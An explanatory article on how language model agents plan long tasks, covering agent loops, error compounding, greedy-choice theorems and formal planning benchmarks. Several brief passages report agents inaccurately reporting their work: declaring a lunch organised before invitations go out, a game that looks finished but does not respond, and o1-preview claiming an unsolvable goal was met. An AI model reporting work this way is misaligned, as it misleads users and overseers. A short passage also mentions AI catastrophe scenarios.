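# Long-horizon planning by language model agents and why observers overestimate it

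## What planning is and how a language model agent does it

Planning is finding a sequence of actions that turns the present state into a desired one. Computer scientists have written programs for it since at least the early 1970s. A newer kind of planner, the language model agent, is a large language model (the sort of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a plan, software carries out an action, and the model reads the result and writes again. People now give such agents projects that last hours or days, with nested goals and conflicting constraints. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) reports that the best model solved 245 of 360 formal puzzles, against 234 for the strongest specialised planning program. Yet agents still leave many long everyday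 projects unfinished.

Anyone who delegates a project usually sees the plan first and the results much later, so misjudging the results from the plan can do a lot of damage before anybody notices. Some forecasters of AI progress extrapolate from the length of task that agents can finish, so their forecasts inherit any confusion about what "length" and "finish" mean. Some catastrophe scenarios also need an AI system to pursue a plan for a long time and through setbacks. If agents can write such plans but not carry them out, those scenarios are further off than the plans suggest. But unreliable agents may still be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of such scenarios, points out that a system may keep acting while its errors accumulate, so permission to act and reliability need separate assessments.

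### Three blocks and two goals

The standard small example of a planning problem has three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. A robot arm that can move one block at a time has to build a tower with A on B and B on C.

The *state* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. Here, C is on A, and both B and C are clear, meaning nothing lies on top of them. An *action* here is a move. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the robot can make it, and its *effects* are the facts it adds to the state or deletes from it. For instance, putting B on C requires both blocks to be clear; afterwards, B is on C, and C is no longer clear. The *goal* is the set of facts that must hold at the end. In symbols, an action $a$ is possible in state $s$ when $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state $s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup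 \text{add}(a)$. A *valid plan* is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing the goal. Software can check whether a plan is valid if somebody writes the problem in a formal notation, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

If the robot takes the natural approach of splitting the goal in two and finishing one half at a time, it has to undo whichever half it finishes first. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it cannot move B onto C without taking A off again. If it starts with "B on C", it needs only one move, but A is then at the bottom of the pile, and the robot has to take B off C to free it.

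This plan works:

| Move | What must be clear | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | C | A, B and C all clear |
| B onto C | B and C | B on C; A and B clear |
| A onto B | A and B | A on B, B on C; A clear |

The first and third moves serve the goal "A on B", and the second serves "B on C". Dyer's *CS 540 Lecture Notes* explains this for a slightly finer-grained version. The robot has to start on one goal, leave it half done, complete the other and then return to the first.

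This problem is called the Sussman anomaly. Sussman (1973), in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, used it to describe HACKER, a program that improved with practice. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traced how programs of the time handled it. STRIPS, an influential early planner, was built on the assumption that it could achieve the goals one after the other. It put A on B, took A off, put B on C and put A back, using five actions in all. HACKER detected that a later action had undone an earlier result, but when it tried the reverse order it met the same problem and produced the same five actions. Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, used the two conflicts as information about the problem. It moved the subgoal "clear A" ahead of "B on C" and found the three-move solution.

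With blocks, the mistake adds two moves. In other settings, it may be impossible to undo. Tate mentions the task of swapping the values of two computer registers, where copying one value over the other destroys a value that the second half of the swap needs. These are all cases of *goal conflict*, in which pursuing one goal undoes, blocks or uses up what another needs. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, strictly hierarchical planning, which finishes one subgoal before starting the next, does not always work, and a planner may have to break the subgoals into small steps and interleave them. An agent's plan is usually a to-do list with one subgoal on each line, which encourages the mistake of finishing the subgoals one at a time.

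### The plan-and-execute loop

Suppose somebody asks an agent to organise a retirement lunch for forty people on a Friday in June, for at most $2,000. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, supplies the tools, keeps the record and runs the loop.

In a plan-and-execute loop, the harness first sends the model the request and descriptions of the available tools, such as web search, email and payment. The model writes a plan: find a room, book it, hire a caterer, send the invitations. The harness stores this list and passes the first item to an executor, which may be the same model or a smaller and cheaper one. The executor writes a tool call, which is a line of text requesting a search for function rooms. The harness runs the search and appends the call and its result to the *context*, the text that the model receives at the next step. A few calls later,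 the context contains the terms of a promising room. The room costs $500, which is nonrefundable, outside caterers are not allowed, and the house kitchen charges $45 a head.

That comes to $2,300. Booking the room would complete one subgoal and make the next unaffordable. This is the same conflict as in the blocks problem, except that the booking can't be undone. The outcome depends on when the harness triggers replanning. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent whose planner rewrites the plan after every step of the executor, using the current state and the earlier plans and actions. This agent has a chance to drop the room before paying for it. LangChain, a company that makes agent software, describes a design in *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) that replans after the steps have been executed, when the $500 may be gone. The company's initial version, introduced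 in *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023), made one plan at the start and never revisited it.

Frequent replanning also lets the plan serve as a memory for what the agent finds along the way. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a request to follow the top contributor to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The first plan can only contain a step like "identify the top contributor", because the planner does not have the name yet. Once the executor has opened the right page, the planner can write the name into the remaining steps.

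Long projects need such a memory because the context has a maximum size. When a run approaches it, the harness replaces older text with a summary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early in a run may not survive this step, and it advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. The $2,000 limit is just the sort of instruction that could disappear. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) recommends keeping the whole plan in a file, with sections for progress, surprises and decisions, so that an agent with no memory of the earlier work could restart from the file alone. With a very similar file, OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked for more than seven hours from a single prompt. (That is a figure for how long it kept going, of course, and not for how good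 the result was.)

The loop stops when the model writes a message that contains no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives "I added the architecture.md you asked for" as an example of a message that ends a turn and returns control to the user. The basic loop does not compare the final state with the goal unless the developer adds a check or the model runs one. A run can therefore end with the model reporting that the lunch is ready when the guests have not received their invitations.

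### The ReAct loop

A simpler design, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), has no separate plan and lets the model choose at each step between acting and thinking in words. It adds the set of all texts $L$ to the set of actions $A$, so the agent chooses from $\hat{A} = A \cup L$. A text from $L$, called a thought, is added to the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where later steps can use it, but it doesn't affect the outside world. A run cycles through thought, action and observation, though for tasks with many actions the model may write thoughts only occasionally.

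Asked to organize the lunch, a ReAct agent would write that it needs a room for forty people, search for one, read the terms and write another thought. It may well notice the catering rule then and look for another room. Its thoughts may even include a plan, since some of the examples Yao and colleagues give set up plans and adjust them. But no part of the harness makes the agent follow that plan, or keeps the caterer and the invitations on a list until someone deals with them.

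*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls ReAct myopic, and calls plan-and-execute brittle because an early failure can invalidate the rest of the plan. Yao and colleagues found ReAct runs in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. They counted these among the reasoning errors, which made up 47% of the failed question-answering runs they labelled by hand. ReAct also needs a new model call and a new round of reasoning for every action, which adds up over many actions, as *As Expected?* (2026) explains. A common compromise is to make a short plan and run a ReAct loop within each step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) treats this as a variety of plan-and-execute, so the two designs overlap.

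An explicit plan by itself helped only a little in Erdogan and colleagues' tests on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on websites. An off-the-shelf model succeeded on 9.85% of the tasks, and using a separate planner and executor raised this to 14.21%. The full system, with both parts trained on synthetic examples, reached 57.58%. Newer models seem to need less external structure. In a 2026 post on harness design, an engineer at Anthropic described no longer dividing the work of building an application into short sprints once Claude Opus 4.6 was available. The engineer kept the planner, because without it the agent started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The engineer also told the planner to leave out technical detail, fearing that an early error would spread through the later work. This is one developer's experience with a few builds, so it is weak evidence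 about agents in general.

### Four abilities under one word

"Planning" covers at least four abilities, and the blocks are enough to tell them apart.

*Describing a plausible plan* is possible without checking that each step can be done. "Put A on B, then put B on C" reads well and mentions both goals, but the second step is impossible once A is on B. *Producing a valid plan*, such as the three moves in the table, requires tracking the preconditions and effects of each action. *Carrying out a plan* can fail even when the plan is correct, because the agent may grasp the wrong block, or stop after two moves and report that the tower is finished. *Revising a plan* becomes necessary when an action has an unexpected result, such as C slipping and landing on B. The agent then has to notice the slip, work out the new state and find a way to the goal from there.

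Evidence for one of these abilities is not evidence for the others. The puzzles that Corrêa and colleagues used strictly test whether a plan is valid, but the model never has to act or recover from anything, because the prompt contains the whole problem, every action does exactly what its definition states, and a checker judges the plan afterwards. Completing a task does not prove that the agent had a valid plan, because a ReAct agent can succeed by trial and error. An agent may also have everything it needs to revise its plan without revising it well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the cycle of assessing, acting, observing and reassessing as a pattern of interaction, which does not establish that an extended plan will succeed.

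The four are harder to separate in everyday projects. Nobody has written down the preconditions and effects of emailing a caterer, so software can't check whether the lunch plan is valid, and a reader can only judge whether it sounds right. Finished work can also look better than it is. In the Anthropic engineer's comparison, a single agent without a planner built a program for making video games. The application looked roughly as expected at first, but nothing in the game responded to the controls.

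### How long is a long task?

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's *horizon* as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. It distinguishes this from the amount of text a model can take in at once (its context) and from whether a system retains information between sessions. A model with a short context can complete a long task if its harness summarises the work as it goes, and a model with a very large context may still start each session with no information from earlier ones.

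*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the minimum number of effective actions an optimal agent would need, written $H^*$. In the paper's example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has $H^* = 8$, from the search through the price filter to the checkout. The number of actions an agent actually takes doesn't measure the horizon, because agents waste actions. A simple task is still short when an agent takes fifty actions on it because it keeps failing at the same point. The blocks problem has a horizon of three by this count, even though STRIPS took five actions.

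Wang and colleagues measure nesting separately, as *compositional depth*, the number of nested subgoals or conditional branches in a task. A plain sequence has depth 1, while "if A holds, carry out plan B, otherwise plan C, then merge the results" has depth 3. A task can be very long but hardly nested. For example, GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one of Corrêa and colleagues' puzzles, in which a lift repeatedly picks up passengers and drops them off.

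Forecasters mostly measure task length in human working time. Researchers establish how long a skilled person needs for each task and then find the length at which an agent succeeds at a fixed rate, often 50%. A time horizon of four hours at that rate means the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. It does not mean the agent can work for four hours or should be relied on for a job of that size. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, from around the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, cites measurements by the evaluation organisation METR in which the time horizon doubles roughly every seven months. Chen and colleagues accept the growth as measured but note disputes over whether the tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether the results carry over to messier work.

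None of these measures reflects goal conflict. The blocks problem takes three moves and a person can solve it in seconds, but STRIPS could not find the shortest plan because the difficulty lies entirely in the order of the moves.

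## Theory of how errors accumulate and local choices mislead

A project can be hard because it is long or because its parts interact, and each difficulty has its own theory. The first describes how fast the chance of success falls as the number of steps grows, given that any step may go wrong. The second describes how a single early choice that looks good can spoil later steps, like putting A on B too soon in the blocks problem.

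### The compounding formula

Suppose a project has $n$ steps, all of them necessary, and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before. It gets the first two right with probability $p \times p$, the first three with probability $p^3$, and so on:

$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

An agent with $p = 0.99$ completes ten steps 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. It has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, or about 693 with $p = 0.999$. If $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ is the error rate per step, the chance is even at roughly $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps, so an agent must cut its error rate to a tenth to go ten times as far. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the matching bound $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, which shows that the chance of completing $n$ steps declines exponentially.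 To finish 100 steps nine times out of ten, an agent can make at most about one error per 950 steps on average.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the same law with human working time in place of steps. The agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, so doubling the task squares the success rate. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The law also predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50% success, and that the length for 99% is about a seventieth. (The measured gap between the 80% and 50% lengths is wider, at four to six times, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).)

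### What recovery changes

The formula gives the agent no chance to correct a mistake. Suppose it catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors before they do any harm. The chance that a step goes right, or goes wrong and gets repaired, is then

$$p' = 1 - (1-p)(1-c)$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$, this comes to 0.999, so repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Success at 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

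Whether agents catch that many depends on how visible the errors are. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an experiment in which researchers planted faults in agents' tools. The agents reported the fault 91% of the time when the tool returned an open error, and 59% of the time when it returned a believable but incorrect value. If they also repaired everything they flagged, the 37% would rise to 91% at the first detection rate and 66% at the second.

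The repair also has to come in time. Wang, Wen and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability $q$. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability $r$ and fails for good with probability $b$. With $q = 0.03$, $b = 0.05$ and no recovery, only about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, and about half of those contain an error. Raising $r$ to 0.25 increases the share that have not failed to about 60%, because a contaminated run is then repaired before it fails with probability $r/(r+b)$, or five times in six. The parameters are illustrative, and in practice they differ from one kind of mistake to another. An agent that emails the wrong caterer can send another email, but one that pays a nonrefundable $500 for the wrong room goes from clean to failed in a single step.

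The same team had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Having the evidence in context therefore does not ensure that agents use it. These percentages are not estimates of $c$ or $r$, because a sample of failures excludes every run that a repair saved.

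### When the steps are not independent

An exact version of the formula exists for any chain of steps. Let $\lambda_t$ be the chance that a run first fails at step $t$, given that it has not failed earlier. Then

$$\Pr(\text{no failure in } n \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

This reduces to $p^n$ only if $\lambda_t$ is the same at every step. $\lambda_t$ often varies, and real success rates can be well above or below $p^n$.

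When errors cluster in some projects, an agent completes a higher share of projects than $p^n$, where $p$ is its average accuracy per step and $n$ is the number of steps. For example, an agent that never errs on half of its projects and errs on 2% of steps in the other half has an average accuracy of 99% per step. It completes 57% of 100-step projects, compared with 37% if its accuracy were 99% on every project. Any spread in difficulty across projects has this effect, since $p^n$ is a convex function of $p$.

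*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap of this kind. The team gave 19 models workflows of up to 20 subtasks, each involving requests to a simulated web service, and also tested the models on the subtasks separately. Multiplying the separate pass rates predicted that the models would pass 41.4% of the 20-subtask workflows. They passed 74.4%, excluding two groups of workflows that included many no model ever passed. Wan and colleagues think part of the gap is real, because a model that copes with the early parts of a workflow tends to cope with the later ones. The rest is due to grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier results that later ones depended on. Successful runs used a median of 14 tool calls, so many of the 20 "steps" were unnecessary, and the prediction should have multiplied fewer than 20 pass rates.

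Success rates fall below the prediction when one error makes the next more likely. For instance, when researchers planted wrong answers in a model's history, its later accuracy fell. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite weaker evidence from GPT-4 editing code. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that drop probably reflects harder files, on which any edit is more likely to fail.

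The length of the task can also lower $p$ from the start. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic, $x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$, in which each result feeds into the next. Some chains had 48 steps, and others were only the first 24 steps of those chains. The model got the 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. Squaring the first rate predicts that 76% of runs will get all 48 steps right, but only 72% got even the first half right. In a follow-up experiment, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So raising an agent's accuracy on short tasks to the $n$th power may still overestimate its accuracy on long ones.

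Success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show which of these effects is at work. Ord has since withdrawn his assumption of a constant failure rate, concluding in 2026 that the rate seems to decline as a task goes on. But Zhao proves that the same success rates could also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, or from failure rates that rise within each task.

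Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model", which seems about right. It shows how demanding a long chain is, but it doesn't predict well how a particular agent will do on one.

### A choice that looks right

The compounding formula describes accidental errors, but an agent may also fail by consistently choosing what looks best at each step. Suppose the agent organising the retirement lunch has found two rooms. Room A is the one that requires using the house kitchen, at $45 a head. Room B costs more to rent but allows an outside caterer, who charges $30 a head.

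| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Room | $500 | $700 |
| Food for forty | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| Total | $2,300 | $1,900 |

An agent that compares the rooms by price books room A and then can't feed the guests within its $2,000 budget. Switching to room B afterwards doesn't help, because the remaining $1,500 won't cover that room and its caterer.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning in language models has this flaw. They model it as a *step-wise greedy policy*, a rule that gives each available action $a$ in state $s$ a local score $\hat{u}(s,a)$ and takes the action with the highest score:

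$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) \in \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s,a)$$

For the lunch, the score could be the negative of the room's price. Room A then scores −500 and room B −700, and the score doesn't include the food.

Their Proposition 3.1 states that such a policy can do arbitrarily worse than the best one. For any score that ranks some action $a$ above another action $b$, any horizon of at least two actions and any number $M > 0$, there is a deterministic environment where the greedy policy earns 0 and the best policy earns at least $M$. The proof is an abstract version of the lunch example. Neither action gives an immediate reward, but $a$ leads to a state where the only continuation earns 0, and $b$ leads to a state where it earns $M$. The greedy policy takes $a$ because it has the higher score.

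Keeping several options open is not always enough to fix this. Beam search extends many partial plans at once and keeps the $B$ plans with the highest total scores, but Proposition 3.2 shows that no fixed $B$ is enough. If the agent has $B + 1$ decoy actions that each score 1 and one good action that scores 0, the search discards the good action at the first cut, before any information about its payoff arrives. For example, if the beam width is eight and nine cheap rooms each require clients to use the room's own expensive kitchen, the agent would discard room B before pricing the food.

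Proposition 3.3 concerns *lookahead*, or judging an action by simulating what would follow from it. In the two-action trap, a policy that simulates one further step compares 0 with $M$ and takes $b$. So in some environments, every policy that relies on the local scores alone earns nothing, while one step of lookahead achieves the best possible result.

Lookahead has a blind spot of its own, though, just beyond the point where the simulation stops. The paper's appendix proves that a policy that counts rewards over the next $k$ actions can fall short of the optimum by at least

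$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where $H$ is the horizon in actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single action. For 100 actions and $k = 3$, that is 24 missed rewards of the largest size.

The propositions are correct, but they establish less than the paper's title suggests. In each proof, the local score contains no information about what comes later. If the score equaled the best total an agent could still achieve after each action, taking the highest-scoring action at every step would be optimal, a standard result in dynamic programming. The lookahead policy also has the true rules of the environment, which the greedy policy cannot use. So the propositions show that ranking actions without information about their consequences comes with no guarantee, but not that a language model ranks actions this way.

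### Traps in a knowledge graph

To test the idea, Wang, Wu and colleagues used questions about a *knowledge graph*, a network of things linked by relations such as "born in". To find the currency of a person's native country, for example, the model must move from the person to the birthplace, then to the country and then to the currency. The team supplied a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, so missing information could not cause a failure. They mostly used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and changed only the rule for choosing the next link. The "single step" rule took the link with the best local score, beam search kept eight partial routes, and lookahead simulated two moves.

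They also identified traps at the first move, which were links that had a high local score but led to much longer routes or away from the answer altogether. The single-step rule chose a trap 55.6% of the time, compared with 23.6% for lookahead. All three rules performed equally well when the team forced a correct first move, and all three failed when it forced a trap.

The forced traps are weak evidence, because some of them make the answer unreachable by definition. The forced correct moves are better evidence, because they trace the difference between the rules to the first choice. But in two of the three question sets, the routes typically have only one to four links, so the first choice is a large part of the task, and the result may not carry over to a project with hundreds of actions. Beam search also chose traps 71.9% of the time, more often than the single-step rule, yet answered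 more questions correctly, so the first move cannot fully explain the results.

The team's remedy is FLARE, short for Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation. It runs 16 simulations before each move, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. From the current state, a language model proposes up to eight actions worth considering.
2. Each simulation follows a route up to three moves deep. At every state it picks the action with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\log N(s)/(N(s,a)+1)}$. Here, $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations through that action, $N$ counts visits, and $c = 1.4$. The second term steers the search towards actions it has rarely tried.
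3. A language model scores the whole route, and the program uses that score to update $Q$ for every action along it. A bad ending therefore lowers the value of the first move.
4. The agent takes the first move with the highest $Q$, then starts again from the new state.

The accuracy figures below are averages across four models and two harnesses on ComplexWebQuestions, one of the three question sets. The other columns combine all three sets.

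| Rule | Correct answers | Trap at first move | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much stronger GPT-4o with the single-step rule in five of the six combinations of question set and harness, and in the sixth it scored 58.1% to GPT-4o's 58.2%. This is good evidence that search can make up for a weaker model when the agent knows the rules of its environment. Even so, FLARE recovered from fewer than a third of its first errors. In the failed runs that the team reviewed by hand, FLARE made fewer bad early choices, but a larger share of its failures came from going in circles or stopping too soon.

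FLARE also needs a way to predict the result of each action it simulates. In a knowledge graph, the program can look up where each link leads, but an agent planning a lunch has to guess what the caterer will reply. The compounding formula applies to these simulated steps too. If the agent guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, a three-step simulation is right only 73% of the time. The paper describes random or partly hidden environments as outside its scope.

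### Whether a reasoning model is greedy

The single-step rule was short-sighted by design, since it took whichever link had the highest local score. A reasoning model writes out a long train of thought before it acts. It can write that room A requires the house kitchen, that forty meals at $45 come to $1,800, and that the total would be over the limit. That text is in the context when the model chooses a room, so the choice still happens in a single step but depends on a simulated consequence. The proofs do not apply to such a choice unless the simulation stops short or goes wrong.

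One of the paper's own results also suggests that an agent can look ahead without a separate search program. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, a ReAct agent succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and the same agent with FLARE succeeded on 77.8%. A model that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded on 77.4% without any external search. With 200 tasks per method, it trailed the FLARE agent by less than one task. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this model has "partial" lookahead.

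Although language models produce text one piece at a time, they may do some lookahead before writing anything. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews work on a chess-playing network in which researchers found representations of the best moves up to three turns ahead, though evidence from small language models is weaker. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model's computation before an output also encodes later text, often only the next few words or word fragments. This internal lookahead seems to leave room for improvement. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues trained models to run several steps ahead internally before committing to the next piece of text, and these models did substantially better on mazes and Sudoku than models with ordinary training.

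The theorems precisely describe one way an agent can fail, which applies whenever it commits to something irreversible without working out what would follow. An agent that is able to look ahead can still fail this way if it doesn't do so before committing. The theorems therefore do not show that language models cannot plan. The best model solved 245 of 360 formal puzzles, which would be hard to reconcile with a strictly greedy policy.

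### The worst case

Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a planning problem in the STRIPS notation has any valid plan is *PSPACE-complete*, as *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) recounts. This result applies to every planning method, greedy or not. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that every problem in the class can be translated efficiently into a planning problem, so planning is as hard as anything in the class. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) extends the result to a family of related notations.

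The difficulty comes from the number of possible states. With $n$ facts that can each be true or false, there are $2^n$ states, so 30 facts give about a billion, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Memory is less of a problem because a program can reuse it. To check whether one state can lead to another within $2^m$ actions, the program tries each possible midpoint and checks the two halves one after the other. The checks are nested only $m$ levels deep, but there can be a very large number of them.

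If two complexity classes are different, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every planning problem in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. This limit applies to people, language models and specialised planning software, so it cannot explain why one of them does better than another. It also doesn't make a typical problem hard. For example, a robot can rearrange any number of blocks into new towers by moving every block to the table and then building from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that planning programs succeed in many domains despite this limit, and reports Bylander's explanation that they use analysis and algorithms suited to the domain.

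Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has one effect and at most two preconditions, so the hardness does not come from complicated actions. Planning becomes easier if actions never delete a fact, a simplification called delete relaxation. One action can then no longer undo what another has achieved, which removes much of the conflict between goals. Ordinary projects usually fall between these cases. They contain conflicts, but they also have many acceptable solutions and people who can answer questions. On the same assumption about the two classes, no fixed polynomial budget of thinking time is enough for every planning problem, but this worst-case result does not predict whether an agent will manage an ordinary project.

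## Formal planning puzzles and the comparison with planning software

The theorems do not show how well language models plan, so researchers have tested them on formal puzzles, where software can check every answer. The results changed greatly between 2023 and 2026.

### How software checks a plan

A puzzle in PDDL consists of two files. The domain file defines the kinds of facts that can hold and the actions that can change them. The task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. For the three blocks, the domain file could define moving a block from the table onto another block like this:

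```
(:action move-from-table
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x) (clear ?y)
                     (not (= ?x ?y)))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y)
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

Here, ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks.

The checker, usually a program called VAL, runs through the plan from the initial state, testing each action's preconditions and updating the state, and then tests the goal. If a plan moves C to the table, A onto B and then B onto C, VAL rejects the third action because B is not clear. Checking a plan of 1,000 actions takes only 1,000 such steps, even if finding the plan requires a search through a vast number of states. (Most tests treat picking up a block and putting it down as separate actions, so the three-move solution takes six actions.)

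### The early failures

PlanBench, a set of planning tests that researchers at Arizona State University first released in 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports how several OpenAI models did on these problems when the prompt included one solved example. GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206, or 34%. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, GPT-4 solved 14%. The researchers also gave 50 people one random Blocksworld problem each. Of these people, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of the 39 found one of the shortest possible plans, although they hadn't been asked to.

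The team then disguised the names of the actions and facts. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". The rules stay the same, so the change doesn't affect planning software. The International Planning Competition, where such programs compete, adopted this trick in 1998 to catch planners that relied on knowing the domain. Without a solved example, GPT-4 gave 210 correct answers with the original names and one with the disguised names. With random strings for names, it solved none.

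Conflicts between goals explain only some of GPT-4's failures in Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked its plans under looser rules that ignored actions' preconditions and the facts they would delete, so no step could fail or undo an earlier one. About 39% of the plans still did not reach the goal.

### Retrieval or planning

Kambhampati (2024) concluded in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that language models do not plan at all. Instead, he argued, they do "approximate retrieval", reconstructing a likely answer word by word from patterns in their training text. GPT-4's collapse when the names changed is consistent with this explanation, because a renamed problem no longer resembles anything the model has seen. Renaming should not affect a model that works from the stated rules.

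Kambhampati also had an explanation for the many papers that reported the opposite. Planning requires knowing the available actions and assembling them into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. Language models are good at the first part. Someone who asks for a wedding plan without intending to execute it directly can easily mistake that knowledge for a finished plan. In other studies, a person kept pointing out errors until the plan worked. Kambhampati compared this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it.

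*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) adds a more theoretical argument, that a language model takes the same time to produce each piece of text however hard the problem is, whereas real reasoning takes longer on harder problems. This is a good argument about a model that must answer immediately, but it is much weaker for one that can write thousands of words of working first, because the total computation then grows with the length of the working. The results with disguised names are better evidence, but they show only that GPT-4 depended on familiar words, not that every future model would.

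The constructive half of the proposal, LLM-Modulo, pairs the model with external checkers:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. The checkers test it, each for a different kind of flaw.
3. If a checker finds a flaw, the software sends a description of it back to the model, which proposes another plan.
4. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan, or when it runs out of attempts.

Such a system is *sound*, meaning that it never outputs an invalid plan if the checkers are correct. It is not necessarily *complete*, because it finds a valid plan only if the model eventually proposes one. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues ran a loop of this kind with GPT-4 and VAL on 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the loop solved 41, in fewer than four rounds on average. It also solved 35 of 50 failed Logistics problems, but only 5 of 50 Blocksworld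 problems with disguised names.

When GPT-4 checked its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, it rejected correct ones and did worse than with a single attempt. Using an external checker instead requires someone to write it, which Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge can take substantial work. A checker for the retirement lunch, for example, would have to include the rule that room A bans outside caterers.

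### The first reasoning model

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The Arizona group tested it within about a week. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that it solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. On Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 52.8% of the problems, while GPT-4 had solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the strange words back into blocks. When random strings replaced those words, o1-preview still solved 37.3%.

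On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of at least 20 actions, its success rate fell to 23.6%, a much steeper drop than the compounding formula predicts. Even if every short problem had needed only two actions, the 97.8% success rate on those problems would imply 64% at 40 actions, the longest in the set. So the model's accuracy per action must have been lower on the larger problems. One possible reason is a cap on its reasoning, since the amount it wrote levelled off as problems got harder.

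The model was also bad at recognising impossible tasks. The researchers made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a contradictory goal, such as requiring C to be on D when D must also be on C. The model identified 27 of them as unsolvable, gave an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. In one case, it wrote that a goal fact should count as met because it had been true at some point during the plan.

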